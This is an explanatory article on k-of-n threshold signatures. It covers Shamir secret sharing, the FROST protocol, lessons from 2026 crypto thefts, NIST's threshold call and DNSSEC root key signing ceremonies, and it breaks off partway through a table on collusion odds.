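# Requiring several independent signers: threshold signatures, key ceremonies and multi-party approval

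## What it means to require several signers

A k-of-n threshold is a rule under which any k of n designated parties can act and fewer than k cannot. For example, a charity has a 2-of-4 threshold if its bank requires signatures from any two of four trustees on every large cheque. Computer systems enforce the same kind of rule with cryptographic keys, and organisations rely on it to protect digital money, election results and parts of the internet's naming system. The purpose is to remove any single point of trust, meaning a party or component whose failure alone would defeat the system. The parties whose approval counts towards the threshold are called signers. They are usually people or devices, but could also be AI advisors.

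### A system with one signer

Resolv Labs, a digital-asset company, shows what happens when k is one. It issues USR, a stablecoin, meaning a token meant to always trade at one dollar because the issuer holds assets behind every unit. A customer who wanted new USR deposited another dollar token with a program on the blockchain. A service on Resolv's computers then decided how many USR the customer should receive, and signed and sent back that amount. According to the security firm Halborn, if the signature was valid, the blockchain program created whatever amount the request named, without comparing it with the deposit.

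On 22 March 2026, attackers gained use of the one key that made those signatures. According to The Block's *Resolv's USR stablecoin depegs after attacker mints 80 million unbacked tokens* (2026), they used a deposit of roughly $200,000 (other accounts range from $100,000 to $300,000) to create about 80 million unbacked USR. They sold the tokens for 11,409 ether, then worth about $24 million, and USR fell as low as 2.5 cents.

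According to Rekt's *Resolv Labs*, an anonymous account that relays the company's own post-mortem, the attackers first broke into an unrelated project to which a Resolv contractor had once contributed. There they found a credential for the contractor's account on GitHub, where programmers store code. They used it to get into Resolv's code and planted a malicious automated job that copied out credentials for the company's cloud computers. After several failed attempts to reach the signing key, they found a role with enough privilege to rewrite the policy on who could use the key, and gave themselves permission. Auditors had reviewed Resolv's blockchain programs 18 times, but this did not help because those programs worked as intended.

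Less than a month later, a larger theft followed the same pattern. KelpDAO, another digital-asset project, held funds in escrow on one blockchain and released them when it received authenticated messages from other blockchains. Only one outside verifier authenticated those messages. Attackers compromised that verifier and took $292 million in a single transaction. According to the software-checking firm Runtime Verification, they did not exploit a bug in the escrow program itself.

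### Keys, signatures and the 3-of-5 rule

The key in these cases is one of a pair of large, mathematically related numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who asks. It is easy to calculate the public key from the private one, but as far as anyone knows, present computers can't do the reverse.

Signing is a calculation that takes a message and the private key and produces a number, the digital signature. A separate calculation on the message, the signature and the public key shows whether the signature is valid. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the use of the private key. Each signature is valid only for the exact message that was signed, so if a thief intercepts a signed order to pay 100 dollars and changes the figure to 100,000, the signature fails the check. An ink signature, by contrast,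 looks the same on every document, so a forger can copy it from one to another. The only key a checker needs is the public one, so anyone can check a signature without being able to make one.

To set up a 3-of-5 rule, five signers each generate a key pair, and the system keeps a list of the five public keys. It carries out a request only when it has valid signatures on that request from any three of the listed keys. Digital-asset accounts that work this way are called multisignature wallets, or multisigs. Secret sharing can achieve the same result with a single public key, by dividing the private key among the signers. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, a document of the US standards institute, Brandão and Peralta (2026) ask for schemes whose output is interchangeable with that of ordinary schemes with an undivided key. Whoever checks such a signature need not know that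 several parties made it.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, the attackers at Resolv would have had only one of the three valid signatures the program required. The difficulty of getting two more keys would have depended on where Resolv kept them. If all five had been in the same cloud account, under the same privileged role, a single policy change could have given the attackers access to all of them, so they would still have had only one obstacle to overcome.

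### Wrongful approval and lockout

A threshold can fail in two opposite ways. In a wrongful approval, enough signers approve something they should have refused. In a lockout, too few signers are available or willing to approve a legitimate action. With five signers, the number of approvals required, k, determines how many wrongful approvals and how many absences or refusals the system can tolerate.

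| Rule | Corrupted signers that suffice for wrongful approval | Missing signers that suffice for lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |

When any k of n signers can approve, wrongful approval takes k corrupted signers and lockout takes n − k + 1 missing ones. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so if n is fixed, raising protection against theft by one signer lowers protection against loss by one. Improving both requires adding signers.

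The rules at either extreme are each weaker than a single key in one respect. A 1-of-5 rule is weaker against theft, because a thief has five places to try and needs to succeed in only one. A 5-of-5 rule is weaker against accident, because any of five people can stop everything by losing their key. It also gives each signer a veto, which a corrupted signer can use for extortion or sabotage. Corruption therefore affects both columns of the table. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three corrupted signers can approve a false request or block every honest one.

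The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body of academic cryptographers, locked itself out in this way in 2025. It used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots, to elect its officers. Each of three trustees held part of the key material needed to read the result, under a 3-of-3 rule. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his private key, and *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association had to void the election. These keys were for decrypting rather than signing, but losing one key under a 3-of-3 signing rule would likewise prevent the group from signing.

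The IACR required all three shares so that no two trustees could collude to determine the outcome or read individual votes, according to its statement, which Gutmann (2025) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the group of cryptographers evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. For the rerun, the IACR moved to 2-of-3 and, according to the journalist Graham Turner, promised clearer written procedures for its trustees. The election can now survive the loss of one key, but two trustees can collude. Clive Robinson, a commenter below Schneier's post, proposed 3-of-5 instead, which protects against collusion by any two trustees and tolerates the loss of two keys, but requires recruiting and instructing two more trustees.

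Even a temporary lockout can do damage. Resolv needed only one key to create tokens, but it had put its emergency stop under a multisig. The research firm OAK Research reports that the company took roughly three hours to pause the system, partly because it had to gather four signatures, and the attackers converted most of their tokens in the meantime. The auditing firm QuillAudits, cited by Rekt, estimates that monitoring with an automatic pause could have limited the loss to about $8 million. Resolv arguably had its two thresholds reversed. A mistaken pause disrupts customers for some hours and the company can undo it, whereas tokens that a thief has already sold are very hard to recover. There is a case for letting one signer pause a system and requiring several to move its funds, provided that the organisation can tolerate an occasional false alarm, or a malicious signer who pauses it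 repeatedly.

A delay can also ease the trade-off between lockout and misuse. The Liquid Network holds bitcoin in a common wallet and issues tokens called LBTC against it. Payments out of the wallet need 11 of 15 keys, so the wallet would freeze if five signers were absent. According to Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream's Liquid Network*, the designers added an emergency path that lets two of three backup keys move the funds after a wait of about 56 days. The lower threshold guards against lockout, and the wait gives the regular signers time to act before anyone can misuse the backup keys.

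### Possession, authority and judgment

So far, "approval" has meant a valid signature. In practice it covers three things, and an organisation can divide any one of them among several parties without dividing the others.

Possession means being able to use a private key. A digital signature proves that someone who possessed the key signed this exact message, but it does not identify that person. The signatures on Resolv's false requests were cryptographically valid, although the people behind them had broken in.

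Authority is the right to approve a kind of action under an organisation's or system's rules. Resolv's program attached authority to a key. The Block's *Resolv issues 72-hour ultimatum to exploiter for 90% return of $25 million* describes a privileged minting role that belonged to a single account and had no upper limit on the amount. A signature may express authority if the rightful holder made it and the action falls within the holder's remit. Software generally cannot verify that the rightful holder signed, so it treats anyone who can use the key as its owner.

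Judgment means deciding whether the action is right, including whether the payment is due, the recipient is genuine and the amount is sensible. A signature does not prove that anyone made that judgment, let alone made it correctly. A director who signs forty orders without reading them produces the same signatures as one who has checked every figure. At Resolv, even a crude substitute for judgment, such as a rule in the program that a deposit of 100,000 dollars cannot yield 50 million tokens, would have stopped the theft without another signer.

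Someone who keeps three keys on a laptop, on a phone and in a safe has divided possession. A burglar who finds one key cannot sign with it alone, but one person still holds all the authority and judgment, and anyone who deceives that person can get all three signatures. A company that requires two directors to sign has divided authority as well, but only one person exercises judgment if the second director signs whatever the first has signed. A company can also divide judgment alone, for example by having a committee of three examine each payment and a clerk with the only key carry out its decision. A thief who takes the clerk's key can then bypass the committee. A panel of AI advisors would resemble this committee, since the models would give opinions on a proposed action but hold no keys unless someone gave them some.

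Thefts during 2026 suggest that these distinctions matter in practice. In October attackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. The analytics firm TRM Labs concluded that they had made the exchange's own signing system sign for them, and Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* adds that whoever controls that system needs no key. Binance initially reported no sign of leaked private keys, though it had not yet published a root cause. If that account is correct, the attackers took over the authority to sign without ever possessing the keys.

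At Liquid, in September, possession and authority were both in order. An attacker used a bug in Elements, the software that runs the network, to create about 4,000 LBTC with no bitcoin behind them, and redeemed them through SideSwap, a member with a proper authorisation key. About 4,000 bitcoin, worth some $320 million, left the common wallet. Protos reports that every part of the transaction carried exactly 11 valid signatures, and the operators found no compromised key, according to The Block's *Liquid Network restores full bitcoin backing following $320 million exploit* (2026). The threshold ensured that enough keys had signed, which is all a count of signatures can do, but the check on whether the tokens were real failed. Protos also cites a developer, Antoine Poinsot, who pointed out that Blockstream's software had accepted the block containing the withdrawal, while software at Mempool.space,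 another member of the federation, had rejected it. That rejection did not prevent the withdrawal from getting 11 signatures.

A high threshold does not guarantee security. Chainflip, a currency exchange that runs across several blockchains, divides its signing key among 150 validators, 100 of whom must take part in any signature, and replaces the key every three days. In November 2026 a thief took about $4.86 million with what appears to have been a valid signature, according to The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026). The key had last been replaced about two and a half days earlier, so a thief who collected the current pieces one by one would have had to break into 100 validators in that time. A weakness that many validators shared, or one in the system that combines their pieces, seems more likely, but Chainflip has not explained the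 theft and nobody has yet demonstrated the cause.

A threshold of 100 requires 100 separate failures only if the signers fail independently. Three directors who read the same forged invoice can all be deceived by it, and several AI models that learned from much the same text can all make the same mistake. The protection that a threshold of k signers provides therefore depends on what the signers have in common.

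## Splitting one signing key among several holders

A k-of-n threshold works only if k − 1 signers cannot sign. If a system recognises only one public key, someone has to divide the matching private key so that any k pieces can sign and k − 1 pieces are useless. Cutting the key into fragments does not achieve this, because a thief with one half has far fewer possibilities to search, and a holder who loses one half destroys the key for everyone. Giving each holder a full copy would let any one of them sign alone, which is a 1-of-n rule.

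*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduced the problem with a puzzle about 11 scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, one for each group of five that has to be kept out, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution needs only one number per scientist, no longer than the secret.

### Shamir's secret sharing

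Two points determine a straight line, three points determine a curve of the form a + bx + cx², and k points determine a polynomial whose highest power of x is k − 1. Shamir's scheme makes the secret the constant term of such a polynomial, which is its value at x = 0. A dealer picks the other coefficients at random and gives each holder the polynomial's value at a different point. Any k holders can then combine their values to work out the secret.

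All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, so only the remainder after division by that prime counts. Take the prime 17, a 3-of-5 rule and the secret 7. If the dealer happens to draw the coefficients 3 and 5, the polynomial is

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17)

Holder 1 receives f(1) = 15. For holder 2 the formula gives 33, so holder 2 receives 16, the remainder after dividing by 17. Holders 3, 4 and 5 receive 10, 14 and 11.

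To recover the secret, three holders multiply each share by a number that depends only on which holders take part, then add the results. Holder i's multiplier is the product of j/(j − i) over the other participants j. For holders 1, 2 and 3 the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1, so the secret is 3·15 − 3·16 + 10 = 7. For holders 1, 3 and 5 they are 4, 3 and 11, since division modulo 17 gives whole numbers. The sum is then 60 + 30 + 121 = 211, which is also 7 modulo 17.

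Suppose a thief has the shares of holders 1 and 2. By the same formula, the secret equals the third holder's share minus 3, but that share could be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret could be too. For each possible secret, exactly one polynomial matches the two stolen shares. If the secret were 0, the polynomial would be 5x + 10x², which also gives 15 at x = 1 and 16 at x = 2. Because the dealer drew the coefficients uniformly at random, all 17 possible secrets are as likely as they were before the theft. The draw has to include zero. If the dealer never chose zero for the x² coefficient, the thief could rule out 14 as the secret, since the two stolen shares lie on the straight line 14 + x.

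This result holds regardless of computing power. However, a signing key has a public key that anyone can use to test a guess, and testing 17 guesses takes almost no time. Real systems therefore use much larger primes, often slightly above 2²⁵², a 76-digit number. A thief with fewer than k shares is in the same position as someone who knows only the public key.

Shamir recommended choosing n = 2k − 1, so that the key can withstand as many lost shares as stolen ones. In a 3-of-5 rule, that number is two. The scheme also allows some holders to have more shares than others. With a threshold of three, a company could give its president three shares, each vice-president two and every other executive one. The president could then sign alone, which is convenient but makes the president a single point of trust again.

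### The moment when the key is whole

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share. The signing device reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir observed that the device holds no secret between uses, so it needs no protection against inspection. It still needs protection against alteration, because someone who changes its software to keep a copy of the key can sign alone from then on, and the executives may never notice. Secret sharing protects the key in storage, but the key's security during signing depends on one machine.

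There are three common ways to deal with this. One is to give each signer a separate key and count their signatures, as a multisignature wallet does. No shared key ever exists, and signers can act at different times without exchanging messages. But the checker has to know all n public keys and the rule, and many existing systems accept only one key and one signature.

A threshold signature suits those systems. The k holders use their shares to jointly produce one ordinary-looking signature without ever assembling the key. The protocol they run with each other to do this is considerably harder to design and program than a check that counts signatures.

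The remaining option is to keep the key whole inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs with the key without releasing it. The owner can set the HSM to work only after k people have inserted their cards, as the operators of the key at the top of the internet's naming system do. An HSM can use any signature method its maker supports, including those that are hard to split among holders. But anyone who gets past the device's defences has the complete key, however many cards the rule requires.

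| | k separate signatures | Threshold signature | HSM that needs k cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the whole key exists | There is no common key | Nowhere, if the holders generated it jointly | Inside the device |
| What the checker must know | n public keys and the rule | One public key | One public key |
| Whether the signature shows which signers took part | Yes | No | No |
| How to replace a signer | Change the checker's list | Issue new shares | Issue new cards |
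| Weak point apart from the signers | The program that counts signatures | The protocol and its software | The device |

### Signing with a nonce

FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, is one of the best-known threshold signature protocols. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591, specifies it in detail. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which a single signer can make as follows.

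The calculation takes place in a group, which for this purpose is a set whose elements can be added together. Everyone knows a fixed element B. Adding B to itself s times gives s·B, which is quick to calculate even when s is very large. Recovering s from s·B is the discrete logarithm problem, which no present computer can solve at the sizes in use. The private key is s and the public key is P = s·B.

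To sign a message, the owner draws a random number r, called a nonce, which must remain secret and serve only once. The owner then calculates

- R = r·B,
- a challenge c, which is a hash of R, P and the message (a hash function turns any input into a number that nobody can predict without running it),
- z = r + c·s.

The signature is the pair (R, z). A checker recalculates c and tests whether z·B = R + c·P. For a genuine signature, both sides equal (r + c·s)·B.

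The nonce r keeps the private key s secret. Everyone can see z and c, but without r they cannot solve for s. Using the same nonce twice, however, reveals the key. Suppose the owner in the toy example, with the key 7, uses the nonce 4 for two messages whose challenges are 2 and 5. The values of z are 4 + 14 = 18 and 4 + 35 = 39, or 1 and 5 modulo 17. Anyone can subtract the first from the second to cancel the nonce, which leaves 3s = 4 modulo 17. The only solution is s = 7.

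Schnorr signatures are comparatively easy to split because z is a plain sum. Each holder can calculate one part of z from their own share, and somebody else can add the parts.

### Making the shares

The holders first need shares of a key. Connolly and colleagues don't require a particular method for creating them, but describe one in which a trusted dealer generates the key, splits it using Shamir's scheme and then deletes the key. The dealer has to use good randomness and keep the secret values confidential.

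A dishonest dealer could hand out shares that do not lie on one polynomial, and the holders would discover this only when they first tried to sign and failed. A check that Paul Feldman published in 1987 prevents this. The dealer multiplies each coefficient by B and publishes the results, which in the toy example are 7·B, 3·B and 5·B. Holder 2 has the share 16 and computes 7·B + 2·(3·B) + 4·(5·B) = 33·B. In a group with 17 elements this equals 16·B, so the share is correct. The holders must also confirm that they all received the same published values, since the dealer could otherwise show each of them a different polynomial.

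Feldman's check cannot show whether the dealer kept a copy of the key. The holders can remove that risk by using distributed key generation, which needs no dealer. Each holder picks a random secret, divides it among all the holders as a dealer would, and publishes the values for Feldman's check. Each holder then adds up the shares they received to get their share of the group's key. The key is the sum of the individual secrets, which nobody ever calculates. If the five holders pick 2, 9, 13, 6 and 11, the key is 41, or 7 modulo 17. A holder who waits to see the others' published values might take control of the key by choosing a contribution that cancels them out. Protocols can prevent this by requiring all holders to prove that they know the secret behind their contribution.

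### The two rounds of FROST

Suppose holders 1, 2 and 3 want to sign a message. A coordinator, which can be a separate server, passes information between them but never learns a share or a nonce.

In the first round, each signer i generates two nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the coordinator the commitments Dᵢ = dᵢ·B and Eᵢ = eᵢ·B. The commitments fix the nonces without revealing them, so a signer who later uses different ones produces an answer that fails the check. The signer's software generates each nonce by hashing 32 fresh random bytes together with the key share, which gives some protection if the random number generator is predictable. The signers can complete this round before they know what they will sign.

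In the second round, the coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments. Each signer confirms that its own commitments are on the list, then calculates a binding factor ρᵢ, a hash of the group's public key, the message, the whole list of commitments and the signer's own number. From these the signers all obtain the same combined commitment:

R = the sum of Dᵢ + ρᵢ·Eᵢ over all participating signers

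The binding factors prevent an attack that worked on earlier protocols of this kind. A corrupt participant would open many signing sessions at once, wait for the honest signers' commitments, and then choose its own so that it could combine the honest signers' answers from different sessions into a valid signature on a message they had never seen. In FROST, changing the message or any commitment on the list changes every binding factor, so an answer given in one session cannot be used in another.

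The signers calculate the challenge c from R, P and the message, exactly as a single signer would. Each then sends the coordinator a signature share:

zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ + c·λᵢ·sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the signer's key share and λᵢ is the multiplier from Shamir's recovery formula. The nonces mask the key share, so the coordinator cannot extract it from zᵢ. After this step the signer must delete both nonces.

The coordinator adds the signature shares to get z. Since the terms λᵢ·sᵢ add up to s, the result has the same form as an ordinary Schnorr signature, and the coordinator can test it with the same equation, z·B = R + c·P. In the toy example, suppose the nonce parts dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ come to 5, 2 and 4, which add up to 11, and the challenge is 9. The signature shares are then

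- 5 + 9·3·15 = 410, which leaves 2,
- 2 − 9·3·16 = −430, which leaves 12,
- 4 + 9·1·10 = 94, which leaves 9.

They add up to 23, or 6 modulo 17. A single signer with the key 7 and the nonce 11 would get 11 + 9·7 = 74, which is also 6 modulo 17. The three holders have signed with the key 7 without any of them, or the coordinator, ever having it.

If the final test fails, the coordinator can check whether each share satisfies zᵢ·B = Dᵢ + ρᵢ·Eᵢ + c·λᵢ·Pᵢ, where Pᵢ = sᵢ·B is signer i's public value. A signer whose share fails this check is at fault.

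Reusing nonces is as dangerous here as for a single signer. Because FROST uses two nonces per signer, an attacker generally needs three answers made with the same pair, rather than two, to solve for the nonces and the key share. An attacker who already has k − 1 other shares can then reconstruct the whole key. Many single-signer systems calculate the nonce from the key and the message so that a faulty random number generator cannot cause a repeat. This is unsafe in a group because a corrupt participant could ask for the same message to be signed several times while changing its own commitments, and the honest signers would answer different challenges with the same nonces. Connolly and colleagues therefore forbid this method and require fresh randomness every time. Nonces can also repeat by accident, for example if someone restores a signer's computer from a backup made between the two rounds.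 The coordinator can guard against this by keeping a list of past commitments and refusing any repeats.

### What FROST guarantees

FROST's security claim is that an attacker who controls the coordinator and up to k − 1 signers cannot forge a signature on a message that no honest signer has agreed to sign, even if the attacker can get honest signers to sign other messages of the attacker's choice. Under a 3-of-5 rule, corrupting the coordinator and two signers is therefore not enough to forge a signature.

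The claim assumes that the holders received their shares securely, that the nonces are random and never repeat, and that the discrete logarithm problem is hard. The proofs also treat the hash function as if its outputs were perfectly random, a common idealisation in cryptography. The signers' messages to each other do not have to be secret.

If the attackers corrupt a third signer, the guarantee disappears. With only two corrupted signers, they can still obtain a signature by deceiving one honest signer into providing the third share. A 3-of-5 rule therefore requires three honest signers to approve only if all five are honest.

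The checks each signer makes before answering are therefore important. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers validate messages rather than sign whatever they receive. They suggest that signers in a digital-currency system might confirm that a message is a well-formed transaction and that the relevant parties allowed and intended it. But they leave these checks to each application, since the protocol works for any string of bytes.

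### Refreshing shares against slow theft

The limit of k − 1 corrupted signers applies to the whole life of the shares. A thief who breaks into a different holder's computer each year would have the key to a 3-of-5 system in the third year, even if the holders repaired each computer promptly. In *Proactive secret sharing*, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold may therefore be insufficient for sensitive, long-lived secrets. They propose that the holders periodically renew their shares without changing the secret.

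Shamir had already pointed out that this only takes a new polynomial with the same constant term. In the toy example, the holders can add 2x + 6x² to the old polynomial. Its value at zero is zero, so the secret remains 7, but the five shares change from 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11 to 6, 10, 2, 16 and 1. A thief who took the first two shares before the refresh and the third afterwards would calculate 3·15 − 3·16 + 2 = −1, or 16, which is wrong. The holders can refresh their shares without a dealer if each contributes a random polynomial with a constant term of zero and everyone adds the resulting values to their shares.

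When shares are refreshed, a thief has to steal shares from k holders between one refresh and the next. This works only if the holders delete their old shares, including any in backups. Refreshing does not help once someone has assembled the key, because the key itself stays the same. Replacing the key, as Chainflip does every three days, would help in that case, but everyone who checks signatures must then learn a new public key, which a share refresh does not require.

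An attacker can disrupt the refresh itself. If the refresh protocol assumes that messages arrive within a fixed time, an attacker who slows the network may be able to break that assumption. In *APSS*, Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse describe a refresh protocol that makes no such assumption, and prove it correct. It tolerates some denial-of-service attacks that protocols with fixed time limits do not.

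### Signers who abort, and signatures without names

FROST protects better against forgery than against obstruction. Every signer the coordinator picks for a session has to complete it, so one who sends a wrong share or stops answering prevents the signature, even if other holders are willing to sign. This is less of a problem with separate signatures, because the valid ones still count and the requester only has to find a replacement signer.

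Wrong shares are easy to handle because the coordinator can identify the culprit and start again without that signer. Under a 3-of-5 rule with two saboteurs, each failed attempt exposes at least one of them, so signing succeeds by the third attempt. Signers who don't respond are harder to handle because a refusal looks the same as a slow connection. ROAST, which Tim Ruffing and colleagues published in 2022, runs FROST repeatedly with changing groups of responsive signers until one group finishes. It cannot help if fewer than k holders are willing to sign. FROST alone has no remedy for a coordinator that refuses to do its job, but the signers can do without a coordinator and send their commitments and shares directly to each other.

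The finished signature also does not show which holders made it, or even that a group was involved. Holders 1, 2 and 3 produce the same kind of signature as holders 1, 3 and 5. That can be an advantage, since an attacker who studies the signatures does not learn whom to target. But after a wrongful approval, the organisation will want to know which signers agreed to it. Separate signatures would show which keys were used, but with a threshold signature the organisation can find out only if somebody kept an authenticated record of the signature shares, and a corrupt coordinator has good reason not to keep one. An organisation that needs accountability should have the signers keep such records themselves, or use separate signatures if the system it deals with accepts them.

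### Standards in late 2026

RFC 9591 records the consensus of a cryptography research group within the Internet Research Task Force and states explicitly that it is not an internet standard. NIST, the US standards institute, published notes on threshold Schnorr signatures in August 2022 and still lists them as a draft.

According to Brandão and Peralta, NIST's January 2026 call for threshold schemes aims to collect well-documented designs that experts can examine in public. These may inform later recommendations, but the call will not directly produce a standard. Each team must supply a specification, open-source code, performance measurements and a statement about patents. The specification must include a proof of security against corrupted parties who actively break the rules, and a technical argument about attackers who choose their victims while the protocol is running. It must also discuss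 how holders could recover from break-ins, for example by refreshing their shares.

Before submitting anything, a team has to present its plans in a preview. The final version of the call increased the number of preview rounds from two to three (Brandão, 2026, *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop*). According to NIST, these rounds attracted 26, 10 and 24 writeups, with FROST in the first round, and the last talks took place on 13 October 2026. The original timetable set 19 October as the deadline for complete submissions and scheduled a first report for about 2027. NIST later decided to confirm the submission dates only after the third round, and its page on the call listed a writeup dated 19 October but still gave no submission dates.

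Part of the interest in the call comes from quantum computers. A sufficiently large one could solve the discrete logarithm problem and calculate the private key from the public one, however many people held shares. FROST offers no protection against this. NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature standards by 2035, and Brandão and Peralta note that threshold versions used on their own will also be disallowed. Combining a threshold version with a post-quantum signature could remain acceptable, because a forger would have to break both.

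Post-quantum signatures are harder to split. NIST's standard ML-DSA, for example, also uses a nonce and a challenge, but the signer must discard any result that is too large and start again, because publishing it could leak information about the key. In a threshold scheme, the holders must test the complete result without revealing it if it fails. Hash-based signatures, another post-quantum type, have no sums that holders could calculate in parts. The holders can run the hash function jointly on secret inputs, but this is slow.

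The previews nevertheless include three threshold versions of ML-DSA, called Mithril, Quorus and TALUS. ATMACA is a threshold version of FALCON, a signature method that NIST is standardising, and Kettle is a threshold version of HAWK, which is outside NIST's present standards. Haystack and TALH are hash-based. Other teams propose new signature methods designed to be easy to split, but everyone who checks the signatures would have to adopt a new algorithm, which removes one of the main advantages of a threshold signature. Patents might also slow adoption, since the Mithril and TALUS teams both indicated that existing or pending patents may apply to their schemes. These are preview plans, and NIST intends to organise public analysis only after the full submissions. An organisation that needs post-quantum signatures under a k-of-n rule in 2026 would probably be safer with separate signatures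 or an HSM than with any of these schemes.

### What the mathematics cannot supply

FROST's equations represent each holder as a number from 1 to n with a key share. The proof assumes that attackers control fewer than k holders, but it does not show whether this is likely for a particular group. Any k shares can produce a valid signature, even if their holders all run the same flawed software, work for an employer who orders them to sign, or share a mistaken belief about what a payment is for. A better protocol would not solve this, because it would still depend only on the number of shares.

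## How the DNSSEC root key is used at its signing ceremonies

How hard it is to corrupt k signers depends on how an organisation selects, separates and supervises them. The DNSSEC root key, the key at the top of the internet's naming system, is one of the best-documented examples. Its operator normally uses it four times a year, at a ceremony in a guarded building in the United States where staff and outside volunteers must act together. The operator streams the ceremony and publishes its rules, so outsiders can work out what each participant could do alone or with accomplices.

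### What the root key protects

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A user's computer usually sends the name to a resolver, a server run by an internet provider or another company, which looks up the address. The resolver starts at the root zone, a list of the servers responsible for each top-level domain, such as .org. Those servers point to the ones for example.org, which give the address. The original DNS had no strong protection against forgery, so an attacker who got a resolver to accept a false answer could send its users to the wrong computer.

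DNSSEC is a set of extensions that adds digital signatures to the DNS. Each zone signs its own data, and the zone above it publishes a hash of the lower zone's key. The root therefore authenticates the key of .org, and .org authenticates the key of example.org. A resolver that checks signatures can follow this chain down from the root and reject forged data. DNSSEC does not keep the data secret or show who is behind a domain name.

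The root has no parent zone that could authenticate its key, so each resolver that checks signatures needs a trusted copy of the public key in advance. Resolvers store the root's key signing key (KSK), which signs only the root's set of keys. That set includes the zone signing key (ZSK), which signs the root's data. The ZSK can therefore change every three months without any change to the resolvers, while the KSK stays in use for years and is kept offline in a safe for nearly all that time.

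The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit, is responsible for the KSK through an affiliate best known as IANA, which uses ICANN's staff and buildings. Verisign, a separate company that produces and distributes the root zone file, operates the ZSK.

Anyone who could use the KSK could approve their own ZSK and then forge the whole chain of signatures for any name, however carefully the name's owner had guarded their own keys. They would still have to get the forged answers to their victims, for example by controlling a network. A lockout from the KSK would be more visible, because signatures on the root's keys expire within weeks. If nobody could replace those signatures in time, resolvers that check signatures would stop finding any names.

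### One ceremony, step by step

In CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, Duane Wessels of Verisign describes how the participants prepared signatures for the last quarter of 2022. They did so at ceremony 46 on 17 August 2022, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, a dated list of all such meetings.

Verisign starts the process a month or two before the ceremony by sending IANA a signing request. This file contains the public keys that the root will use in the coming quarter, arranged in nine sets that take effect ten days apart. IANA has to sign each set. In 2022 every signature was valid for 21 days, so each overlapped with the next. The private ZSK stays at Verisign, so nobody at the ceremony could use the file to sign the root's data.

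According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), the participants then enter the site through at least four layers of physical security, each with two-factor authentication, while the system records entries automatically and on video. Only a ceremony administrator and an internal witness together can open the room with the safes. This stops a burglar with one stolen pass or an employee acting alone, but two employees who conspire can get past it.

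The room has two safes. One contains the HSMs, the tamper-resistant devices that hold the KSK. The other contains deposit boxes with the smart cards that activate the HSMs. Each safe has its own pair of controllers who can open it, and IANA needs one from each pair. A dishonest controller acting alone can therefore reach either the HSMs or the cards, but not both. Because each safe has two controllers, the ceremony can still go ahead if one of them is ill.

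The next barrier is a 3-of-7 rule. Seven crypto officers, volunteers from the internet community, each carry the physical key to the deposit box where their card is kept. An HSM starts only after three of these cards are inserted, one at a time. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers to come from separate organisations and to have no affiliation with IANA, ICANN or Verisign. The officers must stay while the HSM is active. The 3-of-7 rule is the main safeguard against IANA's own staff, who under the normal procedure cannot use the root key without three outsiders. The cards' PIN adds very little protection. The policy sets it to 11223344 on every card, so someone who gets three cards out of their boxes needs no further secret from the officers.

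These officers also act as observers, as one of them explains in *Signing the root in public* (2025), an article on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. They check that the seals on the equipment bags are intact and that the serial numbers match, which should reveal whether anyone has swapped or opened a device since the last ceremony. ICANN's staff operate the equipment, following a script, and the officers do not handle the cryptographic material themselves.

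The staff start a laptop from a DVD, so that malicious software from an earlier session cannot remain in the operating system. They connect the laptop to the HSM by cable and load Verisign's request from a USB drive. The HSM never connects to a network, so thieves who work entirely over the internet, as those at Resolv did, could not reach it.

Before signing anything, the participants check that the request is the one Verisign sent. The laptop calculates a hash of the file and displays it as 32 words, one for each byte. A Verisign representative proves their identity and employment, then reads out the words for Verisign's own copy, which in 2022 began with "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". The others compare these with the words on the screen. The words would differ if an outsider who intercepted the file, or someone at IANA, had replaced it with one containing their own ZSK. The check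 would not detect a false key that a Verisign employee had put in the original, because both copies would contain it.

If the words match, the administrator tells the program to continue, and the HSM signs the nine sets of keys. The staff save the signed response to a USB drive. IANA usually sends it the next day to Verisign, which checks it and publishes each signature when it is due.

Witnesses record the time of each step and initial the script. After the ceremony, IANA publishes the scripts, logs and photographs. Foley (2026), IANA's cryptographic key manager, announced the materials for ceremony 60 on 19 February. Together with the live video, these records make it risky for an employee to depart from the script, and they let people outside the room look for irregularities. However, a camera cannot show what happens inside the HSM or the laptop.

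### How many people would have to collude

The three inner barriers require seven people: the administrator, the witness, two safe controllers and three officers. IANA claims the chance of finding enough dishonest people for such a group is below one in a million if 5% of those in trusted roles are dishonest. This figure can be checked for the normal route to the key, with one administrator and one witness on duty.

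| Barrier | Who has to take part | Chance that enough of them are dishonest |
|---|---|---|
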